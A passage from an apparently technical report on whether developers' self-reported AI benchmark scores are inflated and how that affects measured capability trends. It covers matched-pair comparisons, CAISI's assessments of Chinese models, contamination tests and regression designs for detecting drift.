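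Ho and colleagues looked for inflation without using matched pairs. If developers train their models for the benchmarks they report, or report only flattering results, their models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on others. The researchers classified a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight large developers had ever published a score on it. FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified met this condition, while WeirdML and SimpleBench did not.

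They kept only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. From these they took the nine reported and ten unreported benchmarks with scores for the most models, and estimated each model's capability separately from each group. To put the two estimates on the same scale, they included one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the calculation with different shared benchmarks.

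On average, estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. To test whether chance could explain this difference, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks into two groups at random, 100 times for each shared benchmark. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37 and averaged 0.22, so the difference was not significant evidence that developers optimise for benchmarks or report selectively.

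They describe the 0.12 units as a sixth of a year of progress. At their headline rate of 0.55 units a year, 0.12 units is 0.22 of a year, or about two and a half months. A sixth of a year would roughly fit the faster rate of 0.689 units a year that they estimated for the period after April 2024.

This test could also have missed a considerably larger difference. If the average p-value of 0.22 is two-sided, only a difference of at least about 0.19 units would have been significant, which is four months of progress at the headline rate. If the bias jumped by about half that amount midway through a three-month period, growth would appear to double over that period.

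The test compares results across benchmarks rather than across testers, so it does not measure the reporting gap. Epoch AI itself ran some of the reported benchmarks, such as FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified. Comparing benchmarks could detect practice on the test task, which raises independent scores too, but it would be a poor way to find a developer who exaggerates a particular result.

It also can't detect uniform inflation, which would only make the reported benchmarks look easier. Even drift could partly cancel out in the average, because inflated scores for newer models can make older models look worse. Comparing how fast capability grows on the two groups of benchmarks would be a better test of drift.

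The 0.12-unit gap could also come from a real difference in skill, because models that are better at the tasks their developers care about would score higher on the reported benchmarks without any inflation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a reported benchmark, and that several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, an unreported test that involves images. They see this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates on code.

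### Why the estimates disagree

The average gaps found by Epoch AI and Donahue differ by 4.3 points, about 3.5 times their combined standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of benchmarks. The harness can affect GPQA Diamond scores only slightly. If a third of Donahue's pairs came from benchmarks with an average gap of 0.7 points, the rest would have to average 7.2 points to produce the overall average. On agentic benchmarks, the harness alone can change scores by that much.

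Selective publication could explain another part of the gap. If developers published only the results that chance had raised, noise of 3 points would produce an average gap of 2.4 points, about half of Donahue's figure. There was less scope for this effect in Epoch AI's comparison, because seven of the eight developers had published a GPQA score. The exception was Mistral, whose model had the lowest independent score of the eight.

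The two projects also differ in that Epoch AI ran its own tests, while most of Donahue's independent scores came from Artificial Analysis. If Artificial Analysis's standard settings lowered scores by 2 points on average, developers' inflation would account for 3 points of the 5-point gap in Donahue's data.

Two measurements of the same model can differ even when no developer is involved. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) reran three models on 14 tests from HELM, a public evaluation project, and compared the scores question by question with HELM's official records. On one reasoning test, the official records contained only empty answers from a model called Pythia, which scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia answered and got low scores above zero. A developer who had measured Pythia correctly would have appeared to inflate its score. On another test, the two runs followed the same procedure but used different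 examples from the same dataset.

Differences of 5 points between organisations' scores are common. Reuel and colleagues examined 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported a result for the same model on the same measure. In 94 of them, the scores differed by more than 5% of the scale. They counted differences in either direction and made no allowance for chance, so the figure is not an estimate of inflation. But it means a 5-point gap for a single model is weak evidence that its developer inflated the score.

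Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that developers had reported on 148 benchmarks. They matched 824 results from Artificial Analysis, covering 13 benchmarks, to a developer's score for the same model and benchmark. This is more than four times as many pairs as Donahue had, but nobody has published an average gap for them.

Lin and Lin used the pairs to study how much weight repeated measurements should get in an overall ranking. In a related test with looser matching, adding the independent scores moved models by an average of 5.6 places in a ranking of 354 when every set of scores had equal weight. This shift can't be converted into a reporting gap, because the extra scores also gave the 13 benchmarks more influence on the ranking. Their method also fits a separate curve to each source, which absorbs any constant difference between developers' and outsiders'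 scores.

An analyst could calculate the average gap from these pairs, but they share some weaknesses with Donahue's. The two scores in a pair may come from different evaluation settings. Even among the developers' scores alone, Lin and Lin identified 38 benchmarks, about a quarter of the total, with unresolved differences in version or settings. They also removed a model's score on a benchmark if their sources for it disagreed by more than 5 points. This makes their rankings more reliable, but it may remove some of the most inflated scores and make the average gap look smaller.

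For now, about 1 point is a reasonable estimate of the gap for leading models on GPQA Diamond, but not on other benchmarks. Donahue's 5 points is the best available average across several benchmarks, but it includes differences in settings and matching errors as well as inflation by developers.

### Could the gap be uneven without anyone noticing?

The two p-values for American and Chinese developers do not show that both inflate their scores by the same amount. If half of Donahue's pairs came from each country, then with a standard deviation of 11 points, a p-value of 0.29 would correspond to a difference of about 1.6 points between the two averages, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.7. The data would then be compatible with no difference between the countries, or with one almost as large as the average gap between reported and independent scores.

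To show that inflation is uniform, a researcher would have to decide how much variation is acceptable and then show that the true variation is smaller. The limit on the slope error gives a suitable threshold. For a two-year series, the error is certain to stay below 1 point a year only if the bias varies by no more than 1.3 points. An interval 6 points wide is too wide to show that the bias varies so little. The seven self-reported gaps in Epoch AI's table span 3 points, although much of this could be noise.

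Donahue's estimates of the capability gap between the two countries also fit poorly with equal inflation. They put the American lead at 6.8% on Artificial Analysis's index, 3% to 5% on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and 1.4% on an index calculated from independent scores only. Donahue attributes the last figure to removing self-reported inflation. But if developers in both countries inflate equally, removing the inflation should leave the gap roughly unchanged. Artificial Analysis also runs its own tests, so self-reported inflation can't explain why its index shows the largest lead. Differences in the choice and weighting of benchmarks are a more likely reason.

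The evidence we have suggests that reported scores are inflated unevenly. Gaps on GPQA Diamond range from about zero to ten points, and the gaps in Donahue's pairs vary far more than chance would explain. This unevenness affects the estimated growth rate only if the gap is related to the models' release dates, and none of these studies tests whether it is.

The comparison on GPQA Diamond is too small to show how the gap changed over time. Its seven models with self-reported scores came out between January and August 2025. A line fitted to their gaps rises by 1 to 2 points a year, but the 95% interval extends about 5 points in either direction, so the gap could have been growing quickly or shrinking.

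Donahue's data describe the situation in March 2026, so they can't show a change over time. A comparison for a single model, such as the US government's for DeepSeek V4, can't either. SPAR includes a chart on whether a model's capability predicts how accurately its developer reports. This would be an indirect test because newer models are usually more capable, but the accompanying text states no result.

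Donahue has made the matching and analysis code public, so other researchers could sort the 194 pairs by release date and look for a trend in the gap. But because the gaps vary by 11 points, they would probably need many more pairs to detect a change of about one point a year.

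## What happens to published trends when the data behind them are checked or replaced?

Nobody has yet sorted matched pairs by date, but researchers have rechecked or replaced the data behind several published results. In some cases this changed only the level of the trend, while in others it also changed the slope because results for recent models shifted more than those for older ones.

### DeepSeek V4

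In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. By CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's self-reported figures, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. In CAISI's tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months, which was longer than its benchmark results implied.

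CAISI's method resembles the Epoch Capabilities Index but uses results on individual tasks instead of average scores. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ). CAISI weights five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. It reports results on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 scored 800 points, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1260. CAISI then fitted one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese models, using 35 models and 16 benchmarks in all. The American line is roughly eight months ahead.

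DeepSeek's scores may all be accurate. To check its setup, CAISI repeated DeepSeek's test on GPQA Diamond and got the developer's result. The disagreement comes from the choice of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 | Opus 4.6 | V4's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cybersecurity | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| PortBench | Software | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 74% | 79% | −5 |
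| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 74% | 72% | +2 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | +5 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | +2 |

V4 trails badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, none of which appear in DeepSeek's report. CAISI's version of the formula ranks two models that attempt the same tasks only by their weighted success rates. With equal weight for each domain, Opus 4.6 leads V4 by 7.7 points on these nine benchmarks. The whole lead comes from the three missing from DeepSeek's report, and the models are practically level on the other six.

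The eight-month figure is open to several objections. PortBench is CAISI's own private benchmark, so DeepSeek can't inspect its tasks or check whether the scoring puts V4 at a disadvantage. V4's cybersecurity score is an estimate from a subset of the tasks. The weighting is also debatable, because ARC-AGI-2 alone counts as much as three mathematics tests combined. CAISI is also part of the US government, which has an interest in how American and Chinese models compare.

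But keeping a benchmark private also prevents developers from training on it. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results and ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings. V4 did equally badly on ARC-AGI-2, which comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, not CAISI. The near-tie in mathematics is weak evidence that the models are equally good at it, because scores above 90% leave little room for a difference. Eight months is therefore a credible estimate of the lag on CAISI's mix of tasks, though another reasonable mix would give a shorter one.

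If all Chinese developers' results were overstated by the same amount, the Chinese trend line would be too high, but its slope would be correct. Overstating only the latest result would also make the slope too steep. Suppose five Chinese models come out six months apart, each eight months behind the American trend, but an overstated score leads an analyst to place the last one only two months behind. The fitted Chinese line then rises 20% faster than the American one, even though the true lag is constant. It ends 4.4 months behind and, if extended, would catch up in less than two years.

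### GLM-5.2 and a changed set of tests

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined another Chinese open-weight model, released on June 16. Z.ai had rated its coding ability roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight coding model, but found that it scored 41.7% on PortBench, significantly below the older Opus 4.6 and slightly below V4. Overall, CAISI rated it level with GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025, six months before GLM-5.2.

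CAISI again reproduced the developer's scores on the benchmarks it checked, GPQA Diamond and the mathematics competition AIME 2026. It also ran its mathematics benchmarks with a prompt that Z.ai provides, and found that scores were 5% to 10% lower without that prompt. A tester who didn't know about the prompt could have wrongly concluded that Z.ai had inflated its scores.

The estimated lag of Chinese models behind American ones fell from eight months in spring to six in summer, but the tests changed in between. The July results table omits ARC-AGI-2, has no other abstract-reasoning test, and adds ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Without the abstract-reasoning domain, Opus 4.6's weighted lead over V4 in the earlier table would have been 5.3 points instead of 7.7. On the eight benchmarks for which CAISI gives scores for both Chinese models, GLM-5.2 beats V4 by an average of only 1.5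 points, mostly because of cybersecurity. Yet GLM-5.2's American equivalent is four months newer than V4's. The change of tests could therefore explain some of the apparent catching up, and comparing the two lags properly would require calculating both from the same benchmarks.

### Where the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its scores

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks in the current version of its index. Epoch AI runs 13 of these itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and uses developers' reported scores for the remaining 14. Most of these 14 are older tests, such as MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag, which Epoch AI added to cover a wider range of difficulty. Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, is newer.

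Developers have largely stopped reporting such easy tests for their best models, so the self-reported share of the data probably falls over the series. Under the rule for a changing mix of sources, this would make the trend too flat. But the mix distorts this trend only if developers inflated some models' scores on these old tests more than others, because the index absorbs inflation that is the same for every model on a benchmark.

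In reply to the worry about cherry-picking, Epoch AI says that its own tests and independent leaderboards report good and bad results alike. This is a good answer for recent models, which have many independent scores, but a weaker one for the early part of the series. For a study of AI prices, *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) traced the origin of 4,605 scores in Epoch AI's database and found that developers had supplied 26% of them. Developers' share was 40% on the ten benchmarks that connect older and newer models in Zhu's own capability scale, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks. Zhu points out that no later public record can replace those early scores.

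Trends based on independent data can also be biased. When a model has results at several effort settings, Epoch AI uses the highest score on each benchmark, which favours newer models and would make the trend slightly too steep.

### Could inflation explain the 2024 acceleration?

Ho and colleagues estimated that frontier capability grew by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.689 units a year afterward. Score inflation alone could explain this increase only if it added 0.337 units a year, which would total 0.54 units by late 2025, about 1.6 years after the change.

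This is 4.5 times the 0.12-unit difference between benchmarks that developers report and those they don't. If the whole difference had built up since the break, removing it would lower the later growth rate to 0.61 units a year. Growth would still have sped up, by a factor of 1.74 rather than 1.95.

An error of 0.54 units is very large in terms of benchmark scores. It equals roughly 13 to 16 points on the published index, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sets the scale. This is the difference between scoring 50% and about 75% on WeirdML, or between 50% and about 95% on ARC-AGI. Both benchmarks have independent leaderboards, so developers could not have produced such a difference just by reporting higher scores.

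The 0.12-unit figure is an average difference between two groups of benchmarks, not a measured change over time, and it excludes any inflation that affects both groups equally. If the reported p-value is two-sided, the true difference could be as large as about 0.3 units. By the step formula, a sudden jump of that size midway through the period would explain most of the acceleration. If the 0.12 units reflect real skill, inflation would explain even less of the acceleration than calculated.

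The acceleration is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues count an acceleration as detected only if the growth rate at least doubles, and a factor of 1.95 falls just short. But they note that growth in METR's time horizons may have sped up by a similar factor in 2024, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to four. METR runs its own tests, so inflated reporting by developers can't have caused that. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a plausible technical cause. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Inflated reports may have exaggerated the acceleration, but they are unlikely to have created it.

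### Removing suspect benchmarks

Zhu tested what happens to a trend when an analyst removes benchmarks that may be contaminated. The study estimates how fast the price of using AI models fell between January 2025 and July 2026 if quality is held constant. For each month, it relates the logarithm of a model's price to its capability:

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect + error

β is the price gradient, which measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model. The month effects show how the price of a given level of capability changes. The resulting price trend has two parts. One is the change in the average price of the models on sale, which rose slightly. The other is the capability term, the rise in those models' average capability multiplied by β. If models get better but cost the same, this term turns the improvement into a fall in price.

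Zhu tested whether the linking benchmarks worked the same way for models released in different years. A benchmark failed if newer models did better or worse on it than their overall capability predicted. Nine of the ten benchmarks could be tested this way, and six of them failed. Contamination would produce this pattern, but so would other differences between models from different years.

Removing the six benchmarks hardly changed the ranking of 496 models. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.998, where 1 means an identical order. But the capability term shrank to 47% of its former size when Zhu did not correct for errors in the capability estimates, and to 52% with a standard correction. With the method Zhu had chosen in advance, the term shrank to 71%, and the change in the price trend was not statistically significant.

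In Zhu's data, removing the six benchmarks halved β, the slope of the price trend, from 1.00 to 0.48, but barely changed the rise in average capability. Taken at face value, the estimates show the average capability of the models on sale rising by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten benchmarks and by 1.55 without the six. The spacing between models changed, and with it the relation between capability and price. The fall in β therefore doesn't mean that half of the measured progress was contamination.

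Agreement on rankings is therefore poor evidence that a growth rate is right. Suppose three successive models have capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 on one scale and 1, 1.2 and 3 on another. The ranking is the same, but the gains from one model to the next are 1 and 1 on the first scale and 0.2 and 1.8 on the second.

A change of data source at the end of a series can also distort the trend, as it did in the first version of Zhu's paper. Zhu estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell by 0.73 a year in logarithms, using data that included August 2026, the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. The live pages covered a different set of listings. Among the 203 models with prices in both July and August, the median price change was zero, so most of August's apparent fall came from the new source. Without August, the rate is 0.51, which means that including one month out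 of 19 made the decline look 43% faster.

### METR's corrected time horizons

METR's March 2026 correction cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less, so both the level and the slope of the trend changed. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 17%, from the 14 hours 30 minutes that Wikipedia's *METR* article gave in February to METR's corrected figure of 11 hours 59 minutes.

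The effect on the doubling time was probably small. If the correction grew steadily from zero for GPT-4 (March 2023) to 20%, or 0.32 doublings, for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), horizons doubled 7.2 times between those releases, rather than the 7.5 implied by METR's earlier doubling time of 131 days. That raises the doubling time to 137 days. For the period since 2024, the same calculation raises it from 89 days to about 93. If the full 20% cut applied only to models in the second half of each period, the doubling times would be about 140 and 95 days. METR's 95% interval for the 131-day figure runs from 107 to 161 days, so the correction is well within the existing uncertainty.

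Other reasonable changes to the analysis would have a larger effect, and most would also lower the newest models' horizons. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' horizons by 5% to 10% in either direction, but cuts Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on these tasks. METR suspects the drop is mainly because Opus 4.6 did especially well on a few of them that require optimising software.

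The human times for METR's longest tasks are also likely to be overestimates. METR estimated that correcting for this would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by about a third but hardly change the horizons of models before Opus 4.5. Both adjustments together reduce Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR warns against relying too much on these numbers. In a hypothetical series of seven models released four months apart, each with double the previous model's horizon, reducing only the last horizon by the same proportion as both adjustments combined would lengthen the fitted doubling time from 4 months to 4.6.

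METR also replaced its testing software in January 2026 and ran five models on the old tasks with both versions. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164 minutes. A trend line through the five models gives a doubling time of 3.9 months with the old software and 3.4 with the new. Much of the change may be noise, because the software made little difference to the three models that METR ran with both versions on its new tasks. Still, a neutral change by an independent evaluator can change the trend's slope more than the March correction did.

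### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after the best reported score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and found faulty tasks. The faults alone don't show that the rise was false, because old and new models attempt the same tasks, and a fault that affects all models equally can't produce a rise.

Such faults would hide some of the progress. If 15% of the tasks rejected every solution, the same scores would mean a rise from 27% to 94% on the sound tasks. If those faulty tasks accepted every solution, the rise on the sound tasks would be just as large, from 10% to 77%.

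Epoch AI corrects its index for faulty benchmark problems. It found errors in 43% of the problems in the easier tiers of the original FrontierMath, so it treats 57% as the highest possible score and counts a result of 40% as 70%. This multiplies both scores and their yearly gain in percentage points by 1.75. The correction assumes that no model gets credit for a faulty problem.

Faulty tasks can exaggerate the growth rate if newer models pass more of them. A test may require a detail missing from the task description, and a model that has seen the original repair could supply it. The share of faulty tasks limits the size of this effect. If 30% of the tasks were faulty, and the first model passed none of them while the latest passed all, they would account for 30 points of the 57-point gain. Success on the sound tasks would still have risen from 33% to 72%.

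The source of the scores may matter as much as the faults. Scale's best independent results on SWE-bench Pro were about 20 points below the best self-reported score. If the starting score of 23.3% came from an independent run and the final score of 80.3% came from a developer, a series that used Scale's results throughout would show a rise of 36 to 38 points instead of 57.

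## How can independent evaluations reveal inflation that changes over time?

The most direct test for drift is to collect matched pairs from several years and check whether the reporting gap has grown. Its main weakness is low precision, since the 194 pairs that Donahue assembled could reliably detect drift only of about 4 points a year or more. The test also misses contamination, because contamination raises both scores in a pair, and an evaluator's mistakes can look like drift or hide it.

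### The drift regression

For each pair, the analyst subtracts the independent result from the self-reported one and fits this equation to the gaps:

gap = μ + g × release date + developer + benchmark + λ × score level + error

The coefficient g is the drift in points per year. The developer and benchmark terms are constants that let some companies and some tests have larger gaps than others at every date. λ accounts for changes in the gap as scores rise, since a developer has less room to exaggerate near 100%.

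It is useful to run the regression both with and without developer terms, because the two versions measure different things. Suppose one company always adds 6 points to its scores, its rivals add none, and the company's share of releases grows each year. Without developer terms, g is positive. With them, g is zero, because no company has changed its behaviour. The trend is still too steep by the covariance rule, so an analyst who wants to know the slope error needs the version without developer terms, fitted to the same models as the trend. The version with developer terms helps to explain the error and judge whether it will continue.

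If the analyst uses the developer's score as the score level, a lucky run raises both the level and the gap, which creates a false link between them. Using the independent score creates a false link in the opposite direction. Averaging the two scores avoids the problem if they are equally noisy.

A straight line can also miss a sudden change. Replacing the date with a separate term for each half-year would show whether the gap rose gradually or jumped, though each term would be estimated from fewer pairs.

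### Which pairs to collect

People tend to retest the scores they find suspicious, and this can create false drift. Suppose the gaps average 5 points in every year, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points. An analyst has a random sample of pairs for the first year, but in the second year outsiders retested only the half of the models with the largest gaps. The average gap in the second year's sample is then 13.6 points. The regression estimate, by the step formula, is a drift of 6.5 points a year, although developers behaved the same way in both years. Outsiders can't guess the gaps that well, but even partly correct guesses create some false drift.

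A list of well-known cases, such as o3 on FrontierMath, has the same defect. A safer method is to choose the models before looking at any scores, for instance by randomly drawing the same number from each quarter's releases. Older models are harder to sample fairly because the ones outsiders can still run are often open-weight, and developers of open-weight models may report results differently from other developers.

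Decisions made after collecting the data also affect the estimated drift. SPAR grades the comparability of each pair as gold, silver or bronze, and flags any gap more than three standard deviations from the benchmark's average. This catches typing errors, but if inflation has recently surged, it will also flag the best evidence of the surge. An analyst should therefore report the drift with and without the flagged pairs, and check whether the share of gold pairs changes over time.

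### How many pairs it takes

The standard error of the drift follows from the usual formula for a fitted line:

standard error of g = spread of the gaps / (√n × standard deviation of the dates)

SPAR gives an interval of 3.51 to 6.55 points for the average gap. Dividing its width by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.78 points. Multiplying that by √n, where n = 194 is the number of pairs, gives a standard deviation of about 10.8 points across pairs. Dates spread evenly over two years have a standard deviation of 0.58 years. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of g is therefore 1.3 points a year.

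A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a drift only if the drift is at least 2.8 times its standard error, or 3.8 points a year. It would miss a true drift of 1 point a year almost nine times in ten. Even an estimate of zero would be compatible with a drift of up to 2.6 points a year in either direction, or about a sixth of the growth rate on a benchmark where scores rise by 15 points a year.

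The number of pairs required rises with the square of the spread and falls with the square of the series' length:

| Spread of the gaps | Drift to detect | Pairs needed over two years | Pairs needed over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8 points | 4 points a year | 170 | 40 |
| 10.8 points | 2 points a year | 690 | 170 |
| 10.8 points | 1 point a year | 2,740 | 690 |
| 3.3 points | 2 points a year | 60 | 16 |
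| 3.3 points | 1 point a year | 260 | 60 |

The smaller spread is roughly what one gets on GPQA Diamond by adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ten-point gap to the seven self-reported results that Epoch AI checked. Concentrating on one benchmark therefore saves a lot of work, but developers can gain little on GPQA Diamond from a better harness, so finding no drift there would be little evidence of whether inflation changes on agentic benchmarks.

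Pairs are rarely independent. If each model contributes four pairs whose gaps have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error rises to 1.9 points a year, and the smallest drift the test can reliably detect rises to about 5 points a year. A developer that adopts a new harness changes the gaps of all its later models, which adds to the uncertainty. If there are ten developers and their drifts also differ by a standard deviation of 3 points a year, the standard error reaches 2.1. Adding more benchmarks for the same developers would not reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between developers.

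Collecting half the pairs at the start of the period and half at the end would cut the standard error by about 40%, but nobody could then tell a steady drift from a sudden change in between.

### Separate trends and frozen harnesses

Most models have a score from only one party, so an analyst may prefer to fit one trend to all self-reported results on a benchmark and another to all independent ones. The difference between the slopes estimates how fast inflation changes, and no model needs both scores. This method is much less precise than comparing two scores for the same model, because differences between models no longer cancel. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points around each trend, with 50 models in each group over two years, the difference between the slopes has a standard error of 3.5 points a year. If the same 50 models had both scores, and the gaps between them had a standard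 deviation of 3 points around their trend, the standard error would be 0.7 points a year.

The comparison can also mislead if outsiders test different models from those that developers promote. If an evaluator first tested models of every kind and later focused on the leading ones, its results would overstate the rate of progress and hide inflation that grew over the same period.

If an independent evaluator reruns old and new models with the same software, prompts and computing budget, a change in the evaluator's method can't explain a growing gap between the published scores and the reruns. Epoch AI already tests models with the same documented settings, and it plans to record the exact version of the code used for each run.

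A frozen harness can put newer models at a disadvantage. A spending limit that was ample for older models can cut newer ones short, and a minimal interface may leave out features that newer models depend on. The effect can be large, as when GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's features. A growing gap between published and independent scores may therefore mean that developers exaggerate more or that the frozen harness has become outdated. Running each model on two frozen harnesses, one minimal and one with the developer's own features, would help separate these explanations. If the gap grows only against the minimal harness, the published scores probably depend more on special features than they used to.

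### New questions for old benchmarks

None of these comparisons can find contamination. For that, researchers need questions that the models cannot have seen.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built such a test for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. The writers tried to match the number of solution steps in GSM8K, and the researchers then discarded problems until the sizes of the answers matched too.

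The new problems had to be as difficult as the old ones from GSM8K, since lower scores on harder problems would look like inflation. People asked to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems or 4.36 new ones. Two models whose training data predates GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

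Zhang and colleagues ran every model on the old and new questions with the same harness, so differences in settings don't explain any drop in scores on the new ones. Scores dropped by up to 8% for some models, including several in the Phi and Mistral families, but barely dropped for the leading models of the time. A trend fitted to the leading models would therefore have needed little correction, while one fitted to all models could have been further off. Models that were more likely to generate the old questions also tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorisation.

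That reassuring result for leading models dates from mid-2024. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports more recent losses of 13 and 16 points on altered programming tasks, but those tests lack the difficulty checks that make GSM1k convincing. New questions of the same type also can't reveal practice on the test task, because such practice improves scores on both old and new questions.

*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) looked for inflation that grows over time in results on SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia articles. Researchers had competed on SQuAD for almost four years, and each new model built on what had scored well before. If this had fitted the models to the particular test questions, later models' scores should have dropped more than earlier models' scores on new questions.

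Miller and colleagues wrote 7,938 new questions using the original procedure and reran over 100 submitted models exactly as their developers had configured them. Scores on the new questions differed by only 1.5 points on average and rose linearly with scores on the old ones, without levelling off. Miller and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of overfitting. A 10-point gain on the old test corresponded to a 9.2-point gain on the new one. Even if inflation caused this whole difference, which is doubtful, it would have exaggerated progress by only about 9%.

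They also wrote tests from other kinds of text, and the results show how a poorly matched test can mislead. On questions about Amazon product reviews, models scored 17.4 points lower on average than on the original test, but each point gained on the original came with 1.36 points on the reviews, so the drop shrank as models improved. An analyst who mistook this drop for inflation would conclude that inflation was falling fast, when the models were getting better at handling unfamiliar text.

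Researchers can also divide an existing benchmark into questions that a model has probably seen and questions that it probably hasn't. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, did this for SWE-bench Verified. They first tested whether a model could complete distinctive snippets from a software project, which suggests that the project was in its training data. They then checked whether the solution to each problem was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Problems that failed either check counted as clean. These are some of their results for the best submission with each model:

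| Model | Release | All problems | Clean problems | Drop in points | Relative drop | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 22.4% | 12.9% | 9.5 | 42.5% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 47.2% | 33.3% | 13.9 | 29.4% | 0.58 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | 63.2% | 53.9% | 9.3 | 14.7% | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.8% | 64.4% | 7.4 | 10.3% | 0.34 |

Wu and colleagues concluded from the relative drops in score that contamination matters less for newer models. Much of the decline in relative drops comes from the choice of scale, since the same number of points is a smaller share of a higher score. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the relative drop fell by three quarters, the drop in logits by half and the drop in points by about a fifth. A line fitted to the drops in points for all 15 models they list has a slope of −1.8 points a year, with a 95% interval from −4.6 to +1.1.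 If that estimate is right, contamination has made progress on this benchmark look slightly too slow, but the data are also compatible with no change over time.

The clean problems are harder than the rest, so the drops overstate contamination. Of GPT-5's clean problems, 14% would take a person one to four hours, compared with 8% of all problems. Giving the clean problems the same mix of difficulty as the full benchmark reduces GPT-5's drop from 7.4 points to 4.1 and GPT-4's from 9.5 to 7.4. The submissions also used different harnesses, which may have affected clean and contaminated problems differently.

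A model released before a benchmark appeared cannot have trained on it, so evaluators can also compare models released before and after that date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) predicted the logit of each model's score on AIME 2025 from its logit on MATH-500, an older mathematics test, and added a term for models released after the AIME questions came out on February 6, 2025. Those models did slightly better than predicted, but with 90 models the difference was not significant (p = 0.15). Even a significant difference could have arisen either because newer models had trained on the questions or because they were better at competition problems.

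*What Improves During Pretraining?* (2026) applied a stricter version of this idea to models trained on text up to successive years. It compared how likely the models were to give the right answer before and after each benchmark's release, and used benchmarks released at other times to subtract general improvement. With that improvement subtracted, the right answers did not become more likely after release, though with only one model per year the method could have missed a small leak.

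All these methods can miss small effects, so it helps to know the size of the effects they miss. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* calibrates its test on 74 copies of Llama 2 trained on known amounts of leaked material, then applies it to 47 public models. The 2026 paper finds that contamination raised most of the public models' scores by similar amounts. But it judges how uneven the inflation is by whether the ranking changes, and, as in Zhu's price study, a stable ranking doesn't guarantee a correct growth rate.

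### A precedent from economics

Governments also report their own economic growth, and nobody can check their figures by rerunning a country's economy. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (Martinez, 2022) compares reported GDP with satellite measurements of brightness at night in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013. More economic activity generally means more light, and a government can't easily falsify a satellite image.

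In simplified form, the method estimates this relation:

growth in reported GDP = (β + γ × autocracy) × growth in night-time light

β is the GDP growth that accompanies 1% more light in a democracy, and γ is the additional growth that an autocracy reports for the same increase in light. To take an invented example, if 10% more light went with 3% growth in democracies and 4.05% in autocracies, the autocracies would be overstating their growth by 35%. That is the size of Martinez's estimate. At that rate, as the Becker Friedman Institute explains in a summary with the same title, true growth of 2% becomes a reported 2.7%. Over ten years, the reported economy would grow by 31% instead of 22%, so the error in its level drifts upward every year.

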